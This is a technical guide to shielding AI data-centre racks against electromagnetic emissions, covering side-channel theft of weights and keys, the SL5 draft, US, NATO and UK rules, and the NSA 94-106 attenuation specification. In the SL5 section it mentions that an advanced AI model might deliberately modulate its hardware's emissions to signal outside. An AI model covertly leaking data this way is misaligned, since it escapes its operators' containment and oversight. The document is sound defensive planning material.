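| Querying the public interface | Part of the weights, or an imitation | A customer account | None |
| Intercepting accidental emissions | Architecture, possibly keys; single weights in the laboratory | An antenna close enough to the machine | Weakens the signal |
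| Malicious software that transmits by radio | Keys, short documents, small files | Software inside the machine and a receiver nearby | Weakens the signal |

The attack in the last row is a separate reason to buy a shielded rack. An attacker who gets malicious software into an isolated machine still has to get the data out. RAND describes research in which software turned a disk cable into a radio transmitter at 6 gigahertz and a memory connection into one at 2.4 gigahertz. Because the attacker chooses what to send and can repeat it, the signal is much easier to receive than accidental emissions. Removing a server's Wi-Fi hardware would not prevent this kind of transmission.

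### Why encryption does not stop the emissions

Operators can encrypt weights on disk and while they travel over a network, so that a thief who copies the file also needs the key. In ordinary computing, however, a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and its emissions then depend on the decrypted values.

*Confidential computing* is meant to protect data during use. The processor decrypts the data only in a trusted execution environment, a reserved area that other software on the machine can't read. RAND recommends that the key be generated inside this area and never leave it, and that the only code allowed to run there be the code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases the reply. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach, which would stop a rogue administrator from copying the weights out of memory. But the arithmetic inside the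 protected area still uses unencrypted numbers, and the circuits that perform it still radiate.

Some systems also encrypt data in the memory chips. That can hide the values sent between the processor and memory, but the amount and timing of the traffic can still vary with the workload. ModelSpy, the attack that identified model architectures from several metres away, relied on those variations, so memory encryption alone would probably not prevent it.

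Confidential computing also has weaknesses against physical attackers. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that recovered secret keys from processors with confidential computing. Both attacks tapped the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory.

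### Keys are easier to leak than weights

According to RAND, many people think leaking a full set of weights through a side channel is infeasible, because the weights are so large and side channels are so slow. The time required is the size of the secret in bits divided by the channel's leak rate. The table assumes a rate of 1,000 bits a second, chosen only for illustration.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
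|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second |
| Page of research notes, 3,000 characters | 24,000 bits | 24 seconds |
| LoRA adapter with 524,288 weights of 16 bits | 8.4 million bits | 2.3 hours |
| Model with a trillion weights of 16 bits | 16 trillion bits | About 500 years |

A channel a thousand times slower would still leak the key in under five minutes. IAPS uses encryption keys as its example of what side channels can reveal, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider keys and login credentials more realistic targets than full weights. IAPS adds that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check this. The agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asher Brass-Gershovich co-wrote both and the 2026 RAND report builds directly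 on the 2024 one.

A stolen key is of little use without the encrypted file, so an attacker who intercepts the key would also have to get the file, for example by breaking into the network or stealing a disk. An operator worried about keys should find out which machines handle them. If a separate server stores and uses the keys, a shielded rack around the GPUs does not protect that server.

### When emissions move up the ranking

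While networks and staff offer an easier route, shielding changes little. As the operator closes those routes, emissions make up a larger share of the remaining risk. If the routes are independent and route i has a probability pᵢ of success over some period, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

| Site | Network | Insiders | Radio | Total risk | Total without the radio risk |
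|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | 50% | 30% | 1% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Isolated, guarded and vetted site | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Perfect shielding would remove about 0.5% of the total risk at the ordinary company and a third of it at the hardened site, although radio interception is no more likely to succeed at the hardened site.

RAND's upper security levels would considerably restrict the other ways to take a model out. At SL4, hardware would limit the data sent over all outgoing connections to a small fraction of the model's size each year. At the suggested limit of 5%, copying the whole model would take 20 years. At SL5, the weights would sit on a completely isolated network or inside specialised tamper-resistant devices. A limit on cables doesn't affect radio signals, so a determined attacker would have more reason to try intercepting them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side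 Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a similar problem with monitoring AI chips under a future international agreement. Devices that inspect network traffic would be effective only if they intercepted almost all communication, so the other channels would need to be suppressed too.

One objection to this ranking is that the other routes can never be fully closed. Many classified government networks run automatic tests for accidental links to the outside world, and an expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. People with authorised access will also always be a risk. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. If they are right, emissions may never be the weakest point.

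The measures that protect a hardened site also make interception harder. Guards keep strangers with antennas at a distance, and searches and bans on personal devices make it harder to leave a receiver near the machines. The radio risk would therefore fall along with the others, and its share of the total risk would rise less than the table suggests. The difference depends on how far the operator's control extends beyond the walls.

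Experts' views on whether shielding is needed seem to depend on their professional background. In the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical measures, including shielding against emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. An outsider can't tell whether the intelligence experts know of attacks that are still secret or are carrying over the habits of government facilities.

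On either view, network isolation, control of copies and staff vetting should come before shielding in the budget, though shielding may have to come earlier in the building schedule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list radio shielding among the measures with long lead times, and IAPS points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later. A company planning a new site may need to reserve space and cooling for shielded racks years before emissions become its main concern.

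### The public record of theft by radio

None of RAND's examples of side-channel attacks involves the theft of an AI model. The most comparable target is an Egyptian cipher machine. The CIA studied the machine's emanations and then picked them up with microphones from an office below the Egyptian embassy, so the leak was acoustic rather than electromagnetic. According to a 1988 US Navy manual that RAND quotes, foreign governments continually attacked American facilities to exploit compromising emanations, but the quoted passage gives no specific case.

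Leaks by people with authorised access are better documented. RAND lists at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that leaked and could not be recovered. Meta had shared its language model with approved researchers before the weights appeared online in 2023. The French company Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

These examples don't show how often each method succeeds. A network intruder may leave records for investigators to find, whereas someone who only listens to radio signals leaves none on the target's computers. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ordinary breaches can stay hidden too. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant one in 2023. The lack of a known radio theft is therefore weak evidence that none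 has happened, though it gives no reason to believe that one has.

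## Check which rules and frameworks ask for shielding

No general US rule requires a private company to shield its AI machines. A company must do so only if it processes classified information, signs a contract that requires shielding, or adopts a framework that does. The SL5 draft is a voluntary framework, but it directly requires shielded racks around AI machines, so it is the place for an operator to start.

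### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the ability by 2028 or 2029 to reach Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues' draft, published as version 0.1 in March 2026, therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. Its listed contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed does not imply endorsement.

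The draft assumes the adversary in the top row of RAND's scale, with 1,000 people and $1 billion, and adds that this adversary's expertise would be years ahead of anything public. An operator that accepts this assumption can't treat the published experiments as the limit of what an eavesdropper could do. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best models would be worth more used internally than sold to customers.

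The requirements for a machine depend on where it is. A *Red Zone* is a physically hardened area where protected information may be processed or stored. Every machine on the protected network must be inside one, including machines in remote offices. A *Weight Enclave* is an isolated part of that network, within a single facility, for machines with direct access to the weights of *covered models*. A model is covered if its capabilities pass a threshold that the company itself sets.

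The enclaves could be large. Training a covered model, running it, fine-tuning it and studying its internal workings all require direct access to the weights, so they all happen inside an enclave. Lower-risk models stay outside, as do the research experiments that AI models carry out. Models served to the public over the internet are also outside, because the protected network has no external connections. The number of racks affected depends largely on which models the company designates as covered, and could range from one cluster of machines with a high threshold to most of the company's GPUs with a low one.

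Shielding comes up in five places in the draft:

| Part of the draft | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture overview | Racks meeting NSA 94-106 for Weight Enclave machines that process covered models | Listed as a key measure |
| Facility requirements | Radio shielding and power conditioning for Red Zones, with no wireless devices | Required |
| Control PE-19(1), on emissions | Radio shielding and power conditioning for Red Zones | Required |
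| Control SA-4, on purchasing | Racks meeting NSA 94-106 "or equivalent" | Required for Weight Enclave machines that process covered models, optional for others |
| Appendix A | Attenuation of the racks, and separation by rack, room or building | Undecided |

The draft's binding text on racks is in SA-4, which specifies what a company must write into its purchase contracts. SA-4 gives the attenuation in NSA 94-106 as 100 dB from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. A reader who checks only PE-19(1), the natural place to look for emissions rules, would conclude that the draft requires only shielded rooms or buildings.

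SA-4 also gives two reasons for the racks. States can extract sensitive information from emissions, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out, without an outsider having planted malicious software. The shielding around a Red Zone already protects the perimeter, so the racks are meant to provide a second layer of protection in case the first fails (*defence in depth*), or to separate machines within the same building.

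### What the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues require the racks but have not settled whether they need the full attenuation in NSA 94-106. In Appendix A, they also ask whether a Weight Enclave should be separated from its surroundings by rack, by room or by building. If it is separated by room or by building, one large shield might provide much of the attenuation that would otherwise come from many shielded racks.

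The draft doesn't define "or equivalent", which adds to the uncertainty. The phrase might allow only another rack specification with the same attenuation, or it might allow a shielded room in place of the racks. An operator that orders racks now should write down which reading it has adopted and treat 100 dB as the current default, which a later draft could lower.

Thiergart and colleagues updated the standard on 4 June 2026. In the updated text, the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* still lists racks meeting NSA 94-106 for Weight Enclaves, and the Task Force's *Open Questions* still includes the attenuation level and whether to shield the rack, the room or the building.

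The technical basis for the Red Zones is also weak. The draft requires countermeasures "per" TEMPEST/1-92, an NSA document from 1992, and the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* kept that reference in June. According to its full title, TEMPEST/1-92 contains laboratory test requirements. A laboratory test measures what one piece of equipment emits, so an architect can't use it to determine how much attenuation a wall needs.

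The installation guidance in TEMPEST/2-95 would be a closer match. The NSTISSC, then the US government committee for the security of such systems, issued it separately. It recommends how to install "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted classified information, and "black" equipment, which does not. An operator that wants to follow the SL5 draft should ask its shielding designer to state a required attenuation for the Red Zone, because a promise to comply with TEMPEST/1-92 would not establish what attenuation is required.

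The draft relies for most of its physical rules on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms where staff handle the most closely held intelligence. A company needs to apply only part of the directive, and which part depends on whether it is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, theft of research ideas and AI systems acting on their own.

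A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the SL5 draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the Red Zone. Appendix A includes the question of whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. This matters for shielding because poor shielding looks the same as good shielding, and the officer who signs the certificate may also be responsible for the budget and the opening date. The draft doesn't assign an independent emissions specialist to check the result, but an operator could still hire one.

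Some answers may come from prototyping and testing. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a description of a research placement with the task force, reports that the team is prototyping data centres with frontier AI companies and preparing the next version of the standard. The work includes physical tests of components and research for a publication called "AI705", whose name suggests an AI counterpart to ICD 705. A company could wait for these results if construction is several years away, but not if it is about to pour concrete.

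### A NIST control outside every baseline

The SL5 draft is an *overlay*, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. US government agencies have to use the catalogue, and many companies choose to. Its companion, SP 800-53B, sorts the controls into low, moderate and high *baselines*, according to how much harm a breach would cause. An organisation picks a baseline, then adds or removes controls to suit its risks.

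The catalogue's control for emissions, PE-19, calls for protecting a system against information leakage through electromagnetic signals. Its enhancement, PE-19(1), calls for following national emissions policies, based on the security category or classification of the information. Neither is in any of the three baselines, so a company can implement every control in the high baseline without considering what its machines emit.

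The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists, to see how well they suit data centres that train frontier models. It found that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings. It recommends starting from the SP 800-53 high baseline and adding an overlay for AI until someone writes a dedicated standard. That is sensible for most threats, but the high baseline omits PE-19, so an operator worried about interception has to add it separately.

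Adding PE-19 still leaves most of the decision open, because it gives no figure for attenuation and doesn't mention racks. PE-19(1) is harder for a private company to apply, because it ties protection to the category or classification of the information, and the government has not classified a private company's model weights. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by substituting their own category, "SL5-protected information", wherever ICD 705 refers to classified information. A company that adopts PE-19 without the SL5 draft would need to create a similar category and decide what protection it needs.

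### Who decides for classified systems in the United States

Different rules apply when an AI company runs a model on classified data, for example for a defence or intelligence agency. The main documents come from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive systems. They are CNSS Policy 300 (a national policy on compromising emanations) and CNSSI 7000 (an instruction on countermeasures for facilities). Both date from 2004 and have since been amended.

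Even US defence sites don't automatically need shielding. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026) reproduces a checklist item that bases the need for countermeasures on a site's location and the classification level of the information it processes. TEMPEST has to be considered at every location outside the continental United States but only at selected locations inside it, presumably because foreign agents can get close to a building more easily abroad.

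Where TEMPEST has to be considered, a *certified TEMPEST technical authority* (CTTA), a government specialist in emissions, makes the decision. According to ATO Pathways' *TEMPEST Countermeasures*, an earlier copy of the same checklist item, the CTTA evaluates the site and recommends countermeasures. The site has to include TEMPEST in its own risk assessment, consult the CTTA, and apply the recommended countermeasures properly. A company in this position should therefore ask its government customer for a CTTA's evaluation before ordering racks, because the CTTA may recommend something else or nothing.

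The site's managers have little freedom to overrule such a decision. An older U.S. Air Force instruction explains that the national committee had already weighed the risks when it set the minimum requirements, so nobody at a lower level could accept more risk. A private company that shields by choice has no required minimum, and its management can weigh shielding against its cost.

The Department of Defense can also impose duties by contract. Its purchasing rules include a clause called "Protection Against Compromising Emanations" (DFARS 252.239-7000), which binds a company only if it appears in the company's contract. Thiergart and colleagues cite this clause to support their Red Zone rules, but adopting the SL5 draft does not make the clause binding. An operator with defence customers should search its contracts for the clause number, including any subcontracts with larger suppliers.

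A handbook from 1987 sets out the reasoning behind such decisions. *MIL-HDBK-232A* is the installation guide that accepted ordinary equipment cabinets as shields under certain conditions. It has staff first sweep the equipment with receivers to find its *equipment radiation TEMPEST zone*, the space in which an eavesdropper could pick up compromising emanations. The next step depends on the size of that zone:

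1. If the zone is small enough for the site to control, the emissions do not have to be contained further.
2. If the zone is too large to control, or nobody knows how large it is, the site should contain the emissions. It can enclose a single device, use racks and cabinets, put the equipment in a shielded room or shield the whole facility.
3. The expected threat determines how much protection the chosen method has to provide.

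No one has published radio measurements of complete AI racks, so the extent of the zone around them is unknown, and the handbook calls for containment when the zone is unknown. Operators can also measure the zone themselves. A company that owns several hundred metres of land around its machines might find that the zone ends well inside the fence.

The third step is harder for a private operator to copy. The handbook refers readers to two national instructions for the anticipated threat, but a private operator has to make its own assumption about the eavesdropper's equipment and skill.

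Phil Chance recounts in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says* that in November 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) ordered radio shielding on the floors, ceilings, walls, windows and doors of every SCIF, including those already accredited. The agency withdrew the order four days later, but warned that planners of future SCIFs should allow for shielding or face the cost later. Chance, who works for a company that sells secure facilities, reads the episode as a sign of growing official concern. The withdrawal also suggests that full shielding is hard to impose on existing buildings.

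The order implies that many accredited SCIFs lacked complete shielding in 2022. In their memorandum for Senator Ron Wyden's office, Jaikaran and Benson write without qualification that SCIFs employ shielding. An AI company that copies a particular SCIF's design should check what shielding that SCIF has, because "built like a SCIF" doesn't specify a level of attenuation.

### NATO, British and New Zealand practice

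NATO divides its TEMPEST requirements among three documents. ETM4U's vendor guide, *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*, describes them as one system. SDIP-29 covers the building and the installation of equipment. SDIP-28 covers zoning, in which assessors work out how exposed each area is. SDIP-27 then sets the level of certified equipment each zone needs.

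The standards are not public, but public summaries describe three levels of equipment. Level A is for places where an eavesdropper could get within about a metre, Level B for about 20 metres and Level C for about 100 metres. A wall can count as extra distance if it weakens signals as much as that distance would. In the far field, keeping an eavesdropper 100 metres away instead of one metre weakens the signal they receive by 40 dB, so distance can matter as much as the equipment.

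Zoning suits a large data centre better than a single rule for every rack, because machines in the middle of a guarded campus need less protection than the same machines beside a public road. The SL5 draft has no zoning scheme yet, and its Appendix A lists the TEMPEST zone classification of Red Zones as an open question. An operator with a large, well-guarded site therefore can't tell how much the distance between its machines and public areas would reduce the shielding required.

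British guidance leaves more to the operator. *Electromagnetic Security*, a white paper by APC Tech on shielding for data centres, describes the guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority as risk-based and not prescriptive. The paper found no performance criteria for emissions in the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance. ISO 27001 leaves the need for shielding to a risk assessment, and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, doesn't specifically mention radio shielding. APC Tech sells shielding and would benefit from a legal requirement, so it is fairly credible when it reports finding none. Systems that handle classified information come under separate TEMPEST rules.

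New Zealand's published rules for government agencies are a useful model for a company writing its own. *Emanation Security Threat Assessments*, part of the security manual from GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency, says agencies "should" assess the threat from emanations as early as possible in a project. Agencies that handle information classified Confidential or above "must" ensure that equipment in secure areas meets industry and government standards for electromagnetic interference. However, not every machine in a secure facility has to be tested against TEMPEST standards.

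Standards for electromagnetic interference are meant to stop machines from disrupting radios and one another. A server can meet them and still emit a readable signal, so a supplier's certificate of compliance does not show that the server is safe from eavesdropping.

### Other documents on AI data centres

NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), contains nothing on compromising emanations or shielding. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and lists the main threats to each part of the system. NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September.

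The draft mentions side channels three times, always as something an attacker exploits through software or shared machines. They might leak data between customers of the same data centre, expose login details from the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely, or compromise work in virtual environments, where several programs share the same hardware.

The omission of shielding doesn't mean that NIST considers it unnecessary, because Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave buildings, physical infrastructure, power, cooling and staff to a related project. They also note that AI data centres lack established security standards. If NIST addresses emissions, it will more likely do so in the related project, although a shielded rack doesn't clearly belong to either because it is part of the building's protection and also houses the computers.

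A fuller NIST framework may follow. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Tomlinson on a security standard framework for AI data centres for a July 2026 workshop, in the same session as Thiergart's talk on the SL5 overlay and a talk on a standard for RAND's Security Level 3. RAND recommends measures against emissions only from Level 4 up, so a Level 3 standard probably won't require shielding. An operator that expects to fall under a future federal standard has reason to follow NIST's project on buildings, but nothing the project has published so far justifies ordering shielded racks.

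RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a complete design for data centres that run finished models. The design aims at Security Level 5 and relies on strict separation between parts of the system, *data diodes* (links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and believes operators could build them with existing technology. It accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

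RAND's summary of the design does not mention emissions. Data diodes and proofs about software would not stop a radio signal from leaving a machine, so the design still needs the emissions protection that RAND's 2024 report recommends at this level.

Other AI security proposals treat interception as a threat but set no building requirements for it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists TEMPEST attacks, eavesdropping and wiretaps among the ways to reach a model. An operator can use such a list to check its risk assessment for gaps, but not to decide how much attenuation to buy.

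### Who must, should and may shield

The table separates binding duties from recommendations and free choices. The duties under the SL5 draft apply only to companies that have chosen to follow it.

| Duty | Who | What it involves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | Operators of US classified systems at sites where TEMPEST has to be considered | Apply the countermeasures the CTTA recommends, which may or may not include shielding | CNSSI 7000 and the defence checklist |
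| Must | Contractors whose contract includes the emanations clause | Meet the terms of the contract | DFARS 252.239-7000 |
| Must | Operators of NATO classified systems | Use equipment of the level set for its zone | SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 |
| Must, if they adopt the SL5 draft | AI companies with covered models | Shield Red Zones, and put Weight Enclave machines that process covered models in shielded racks | SL5 draft, facility requirements and SA-4 |
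| Should | AI companies aiming for RAND's Security Level 5 | Match US protection for the most sensitive intelligence | RAND's 2024 report |
| Should | New Zealand government agencies | Assess the threat early, then decide | GCSB's manual |
| May | AI companies that adopt the SL5 draft, for machines outside Weight Enclaves | Add racks if their own threat modelling supports it | SL5 draft, SA-4 |
| May | Companies that follow a NIST baseline | Add PE-19 and choose their own measures | SP 800-53 and SP 800-53B |
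| May | Private operators in the UK without classified work | Shield if a risk assessment supports it | UK guidance, as APC Tech describes it |

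## Read the attenuation specification

The SL5 draft relies on NSA 94-106 for the performance of its shielded racks. The NSA issued this nine-page specification on 24 October 1994 to replace NSA 65-6, from 1964. It covers the construction, testing and delivery of shielded enclosures. The attenuation it requires depends on the frequency and the type of field, though people often reduce it to "100 dB".

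### The attenuation curve

The NSA gave the required attenuation in a graph, which the public transcription of the document omits. The values below come from *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide by Krieger Specialty Products, which makes shielded doors. They are consistent with the NSA's text, which lists the same test frequencies for each type of field. A plane wave is a signal in the far field.

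| Frequency | Magnetic field | Electric field | Plane wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 20 dB | 70 dB | |
| 10 kHz | 56 dB | 100 dB | |
| 100 kHz | 90 dB | 100 dB | |
| 1 MHz | 100 dB | 100 dB | |
| 10 MHz | | 100 dB | |
| 100 MHz | | | 100 dB |
| 400 MHz | | | 100 dB |
| 1 GHz | | | 100 dB |
| 10 GHz | | | 100 dB |

The SL5 draft's purchasing control gives the attenuation in NSA 94-106 as 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Those figures match the NSA's requirement for power filters, not for the enclosure. A buyer who copied them into an order would be asking for 80 dB more attenuation of magnetic fields at 1 kHz than the NSA requires. The buyer can avoid this by copying the whole NSA 94-106 attenuation table into the contract.

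References to the specification are often unreliable. Krieger Specialty Products misnames the 1964 version "95-6". NAVFAC (2026), the US Navy's construction command, wrongly dates 94-106 to 1964 in its guide specification *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure*. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* describes 94-106 as unavailable for public reference, although the NSA had released a copy by December 2000 after a freedom-of-information appeal. Some buyers and suppliers probably know the document only secondhand, so an operator should try to get the original graph from the NSA before signing a large contract.

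An independent description of the older specification supports Krieger's magnetic values. In *Re: Shielded Enclosure*, a mailing list post, Peter Gutmann (1999) of the University of Auckland discussed a 1998 Air Force request that still cited NSA 65-6. He gave the specification's magnetic requirement as 20 dB at 1 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kHz. A straight line between those points on a logarithmic frequency scale gives about 55 dB at 10 kHz and 90 dB at 100 kHz, almost identical to the table's values. The main change seems to be the electric requirement at 1 kHz, which fell from about 100 dB to 70 dB.

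Several signals from AI hardware fall between the test frequencies, including those from voltage regulators and the GPU signals that *Kraken* and ModelSpy report at 2,565 MHz and 5 GHz. The specification has no standard test frequency between 1 and 10 GHz. A gap in the shielding may leak more at one frequency than another, so a rack could pass at 1 and 10 GHz and still perform poorly at 5 GHz.

The NSA reserved the right to require tests at other frequencies. A private buyer can do the same by naming frequencies in the contract, such as 300 kHz, 2.5 GHz and 5 GHz. The curve stops at 10 GHz, while NAVFAC's 2026 TEMPEST guide continues to 18 GHz. An operator whose equipment emits at higher frequencies has to set its own requirement for them.

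### Why the requirement is lower for slow magnetic fields

Metal reflects electric fields and radio waves strongly. It reflects slowly changing magnetic fields much less, particularly close to the source, so shielding against them depends more on absorption, which is also weak at low frequencies.

A changing magnetic field drives currents in the metal, and those currents oppose the field. The *skin depth* is the depth at which the field has fallen to about 37% of its strength at the surface:

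δ = √(ρ / (π f μ))

Here δ is the skin depth, ρ the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency and μ the metal's magnetic permeability, which is high for steel and low for aluminium. Each skin depth of metal absorbs about 8.7 dB, so a sheet of thickness t absorbs:

absorption in dB ≈ 8.7 × t / δ

The table applies this to a 2-millimetre sheet of aluminium.

| Frequency | Skin depth in aluminium | Absorption by a 2 mm sheet |
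|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 2.7 mm | 6 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.85 mm | 21 dB |
| 100 kHz | 0.27 mm | 65 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.085 mm | 205 dB |

Reflection adds to these figures, so an unbroken sheet can exceed the 20 dB that the NSA requires at 1 kHz. Raising that requirement to 100 dB would be expensive, because absorbing another 80 dB would take about 25 mm more aluminium. Steel with a relative permeability of 200 would need about 3.3 mm more, which would add roughly 260 kg to a rack with 10 square metres of surface. Door gaps and seams could still let the field through.

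Distance also gives more protection at these frequencies. Close to a small source, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so moving from 1 metre to 10 metres away weakens it by 60 dB. In the far field, the same move weakens a signal by only 20 dB. The NSA's text doesn't explain the curve, but metal shielding is less effective against low-frequency magnetic signals, and keeping eavesdroppers at a distance is more effective.

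The 70 dB requirement for electric fields at 1 kHz must have a different explanation, because metal reflects low-frequency electric fields very well. Higher values may have been too hard to measure, because antennas of a practical size are very inefficient at 1 kHz.

The specification sets no attenuation requirement below 1 kHz. A machine that generates 50 tokens a second may draw current that varies at 50 Hz, and a rack that fully meets the specification might not hide that variation. An eavesdropper might learn from it how busy the machine is, but it would be a poor source for anything as detailed as a model weight.

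### Filters, grounding and service life

Every line that passes through the shield needs a filter or another isolation device. For power lines, the NSA requires *insertion loss*, the amount by which a filter weakens unwanted signals on a cable, of at least 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The lower end of that range is demanding because 1 kHz is only about 17 times the 60 Hz mains frequency. The filter has to cut the voltage of a 1 kHz signal to a hundred-thousandth while passing mains power almost unchanged.

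The filter requirement in NAVFAC's 2026 TEMPEST guide starts at 14 kHz by default. A catalogue filter rated at "100 dB from 14 kHz" may satisfy that guide but fail NSA 94-106, so the buyer should ask for the insertion loss at 1 kHz.

The NSA also limits the side effects of power filters. The voltage drop across a filter may not exceed 2%, which on a 100-kilowatt rack could mean up to 2 kilowatts of heat. After ten hours at full load, the filter's case may be no more than 25°C warmer than the room. The NSA document converts this limit to 77°F, but that is the conversion for a temperature of 25°C, and a rise of 25°C is a rise of 45°F. NAVFAC's guide repeats the mistake, so a contract should use the Celsius figure.

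The 100 dB minimum for filters covers only power lines. For copper data cables, the NSA leaves the buyer to specify the filter's type, frequency range and insertion loss in the order. An order that cites NSA 94-106 without specifying data-cable filters therefore sets no insertion loss for them. Using optical fibre without metal parts avoids the need for an insertion-loss figure.

The grounding rule allows only one connection between the shield and the building. It runs from a lug on the shield to the nearest structural member and must have a resistance of 1 ohm or less. With that connection removed, the resistance between the shield and the building must be at least 10 megohms, which shows that no other metal path exists.

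Many ordinary features of a data centre would break this rule, including metal floor tiles, racks bolted alongside, cable trays and the earth wire in the power supply. Metal coolant pipes would break it too, unless they contain an insulating section. NAVFAC specifies an insulating section at least 152 mm (6 inches) long in each pipe or duct, placed within 51 mm of the outside of the shield. An operator should ask an electrical engineer how to combine the isolation with safety earthing before ordering the racks.

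The supplier must promise in writing that the enclosure will keep its required attenuation for at least five years after installation. During that time, the owner should not have to retighten bolts or seams or do other major maintenance, provided they follow the supplier's routine maintenance instructions. If a part causes the attenuation to fall below the required level, the supplier must repair or replace that part.

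A promise of maintained attenuation could matter more than the result on the first day. Krieger Specialty Products says new enclosures made of bolted modular panels provide more than 100 dB and new welded ones more than 120 dB, but warns that both get worse with time. *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a guide specification from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), associated bolted construction with only about 50 dB of maintained attenuation. The Army withdrew that guide in May 2026, according to the revision history on WBDG, a website for building specifications. The two figures for bolted enclosures are compatible if the enclosures start at 100 dB and lose much of it. A rack with removable panels and frequently used doors may age in a similar way.

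The lowest reading from all the tests counts as the enclosure's attenuation. If a rack provides 100 dB almost everywhere but 62 dB at one corner of a door, it is a 62 dB rack. About 6,300 times as much power gets through the corner as through the same area elsewhere.

If the rule is read literally, an enclosure that exactly meets the whole curve would have an official attenuation of only 20 dB, because that is the requirement for magnetic fields at 1 kHz. A contract should therefore apply the rule separately at each frequency and for each type of field.

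### Clauses written for rooms

NSA 94-106 describes an enclosure that stands inside a "parent room", has floors, wall coverings and lights, and contains people who give off heat. It never mentions racks or cabinets. Its requirements for attenuation and filters still make sense for a rack, but other clauses need a written interpretation.

| Clause | What it requires of a room | What the buyer of a rack should settle |
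|---|---|---|
| 3.3 and 3.7.6, floor loads | Attenuation holds as people and equipment move about | The maximum weight of equipment, and whether the rack needs a new test after a move |
| 3.7.3, seams | Workers tighten bolts from the inside only | Nobody can work inside a full rack, so allow outside bolts and protect them from tampering |
| 3.7.6, liquids | Harmless spills and standing water do not reduce attenuation | Keep this for liquid-cooled racks, and name the coolant |
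| 3.7.6 and 6.1, finishes | The contract specifies wall, floor and ceiling coverings, lighting and sockets | Leave these out |
| 3.8.1, doors | Hinges do not sag, and the latch seals the whole edge | Apply this to front and rear doors and to removable panels |
| 3.8.2, ventilation | Ducts let enough air through for the air conditioner | State the heat load, airflow, pressure drop and coolant flow |
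| 4.2.2.2, sample testing | For an enclosure not built on site, the supplier may test a similar sample | Decide whether to test every rack |
| 4.3.1.2, test locations | At least four locations, and one for every 180 square feet of surface | A rack may have only 110 square feet, so name the doors, seams, vents and filters to test |

A buyer of many racks may not realize that, under the clause on sample testing, a supplier could test one rack at its factory and deliver 200 similar ones without measuring any of them. The NSA requires on-site tests for large rooms that are assembled on site. A rack usually arrives assembled, so the weaker sample-testing rule could apply by default.

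Some clauses suit racks without changes. They require the supplier to use new parts, avoid contact between metals that corrode each other, provide drawings and maintenance instructions, and ship the enclosure in a way that prevents tampering. The shipping requirement is useful to an operator worried about hidden devices in its equipment.

The NSA also states that the specification "shall be reviewed at least every three years". NAVFAC still cited the 1994 version in May 2026, so the requirements apparently haven't changed since 1994. Nobody chose the attenuation values with GPUs in mind, though their age alone doesn't make them wrong.

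### Enclosure requirements, test methods and emission limits

Standards on this subject serve three purposes that buyers often confuse.

| Purpose | Examples | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Set the attenuation an enclosure must provide | NSA 94-106, NSA 65-6, MIL-STD-188-125-1 | The enclosure weakens signals by the stated amount |
| Describe how to measure attenuation | IEEE 299, IEEE 299.1, EN 50147-1, IEC 61587-3 | Someone measured the enclosure in a recognised way, and the result could be any number |
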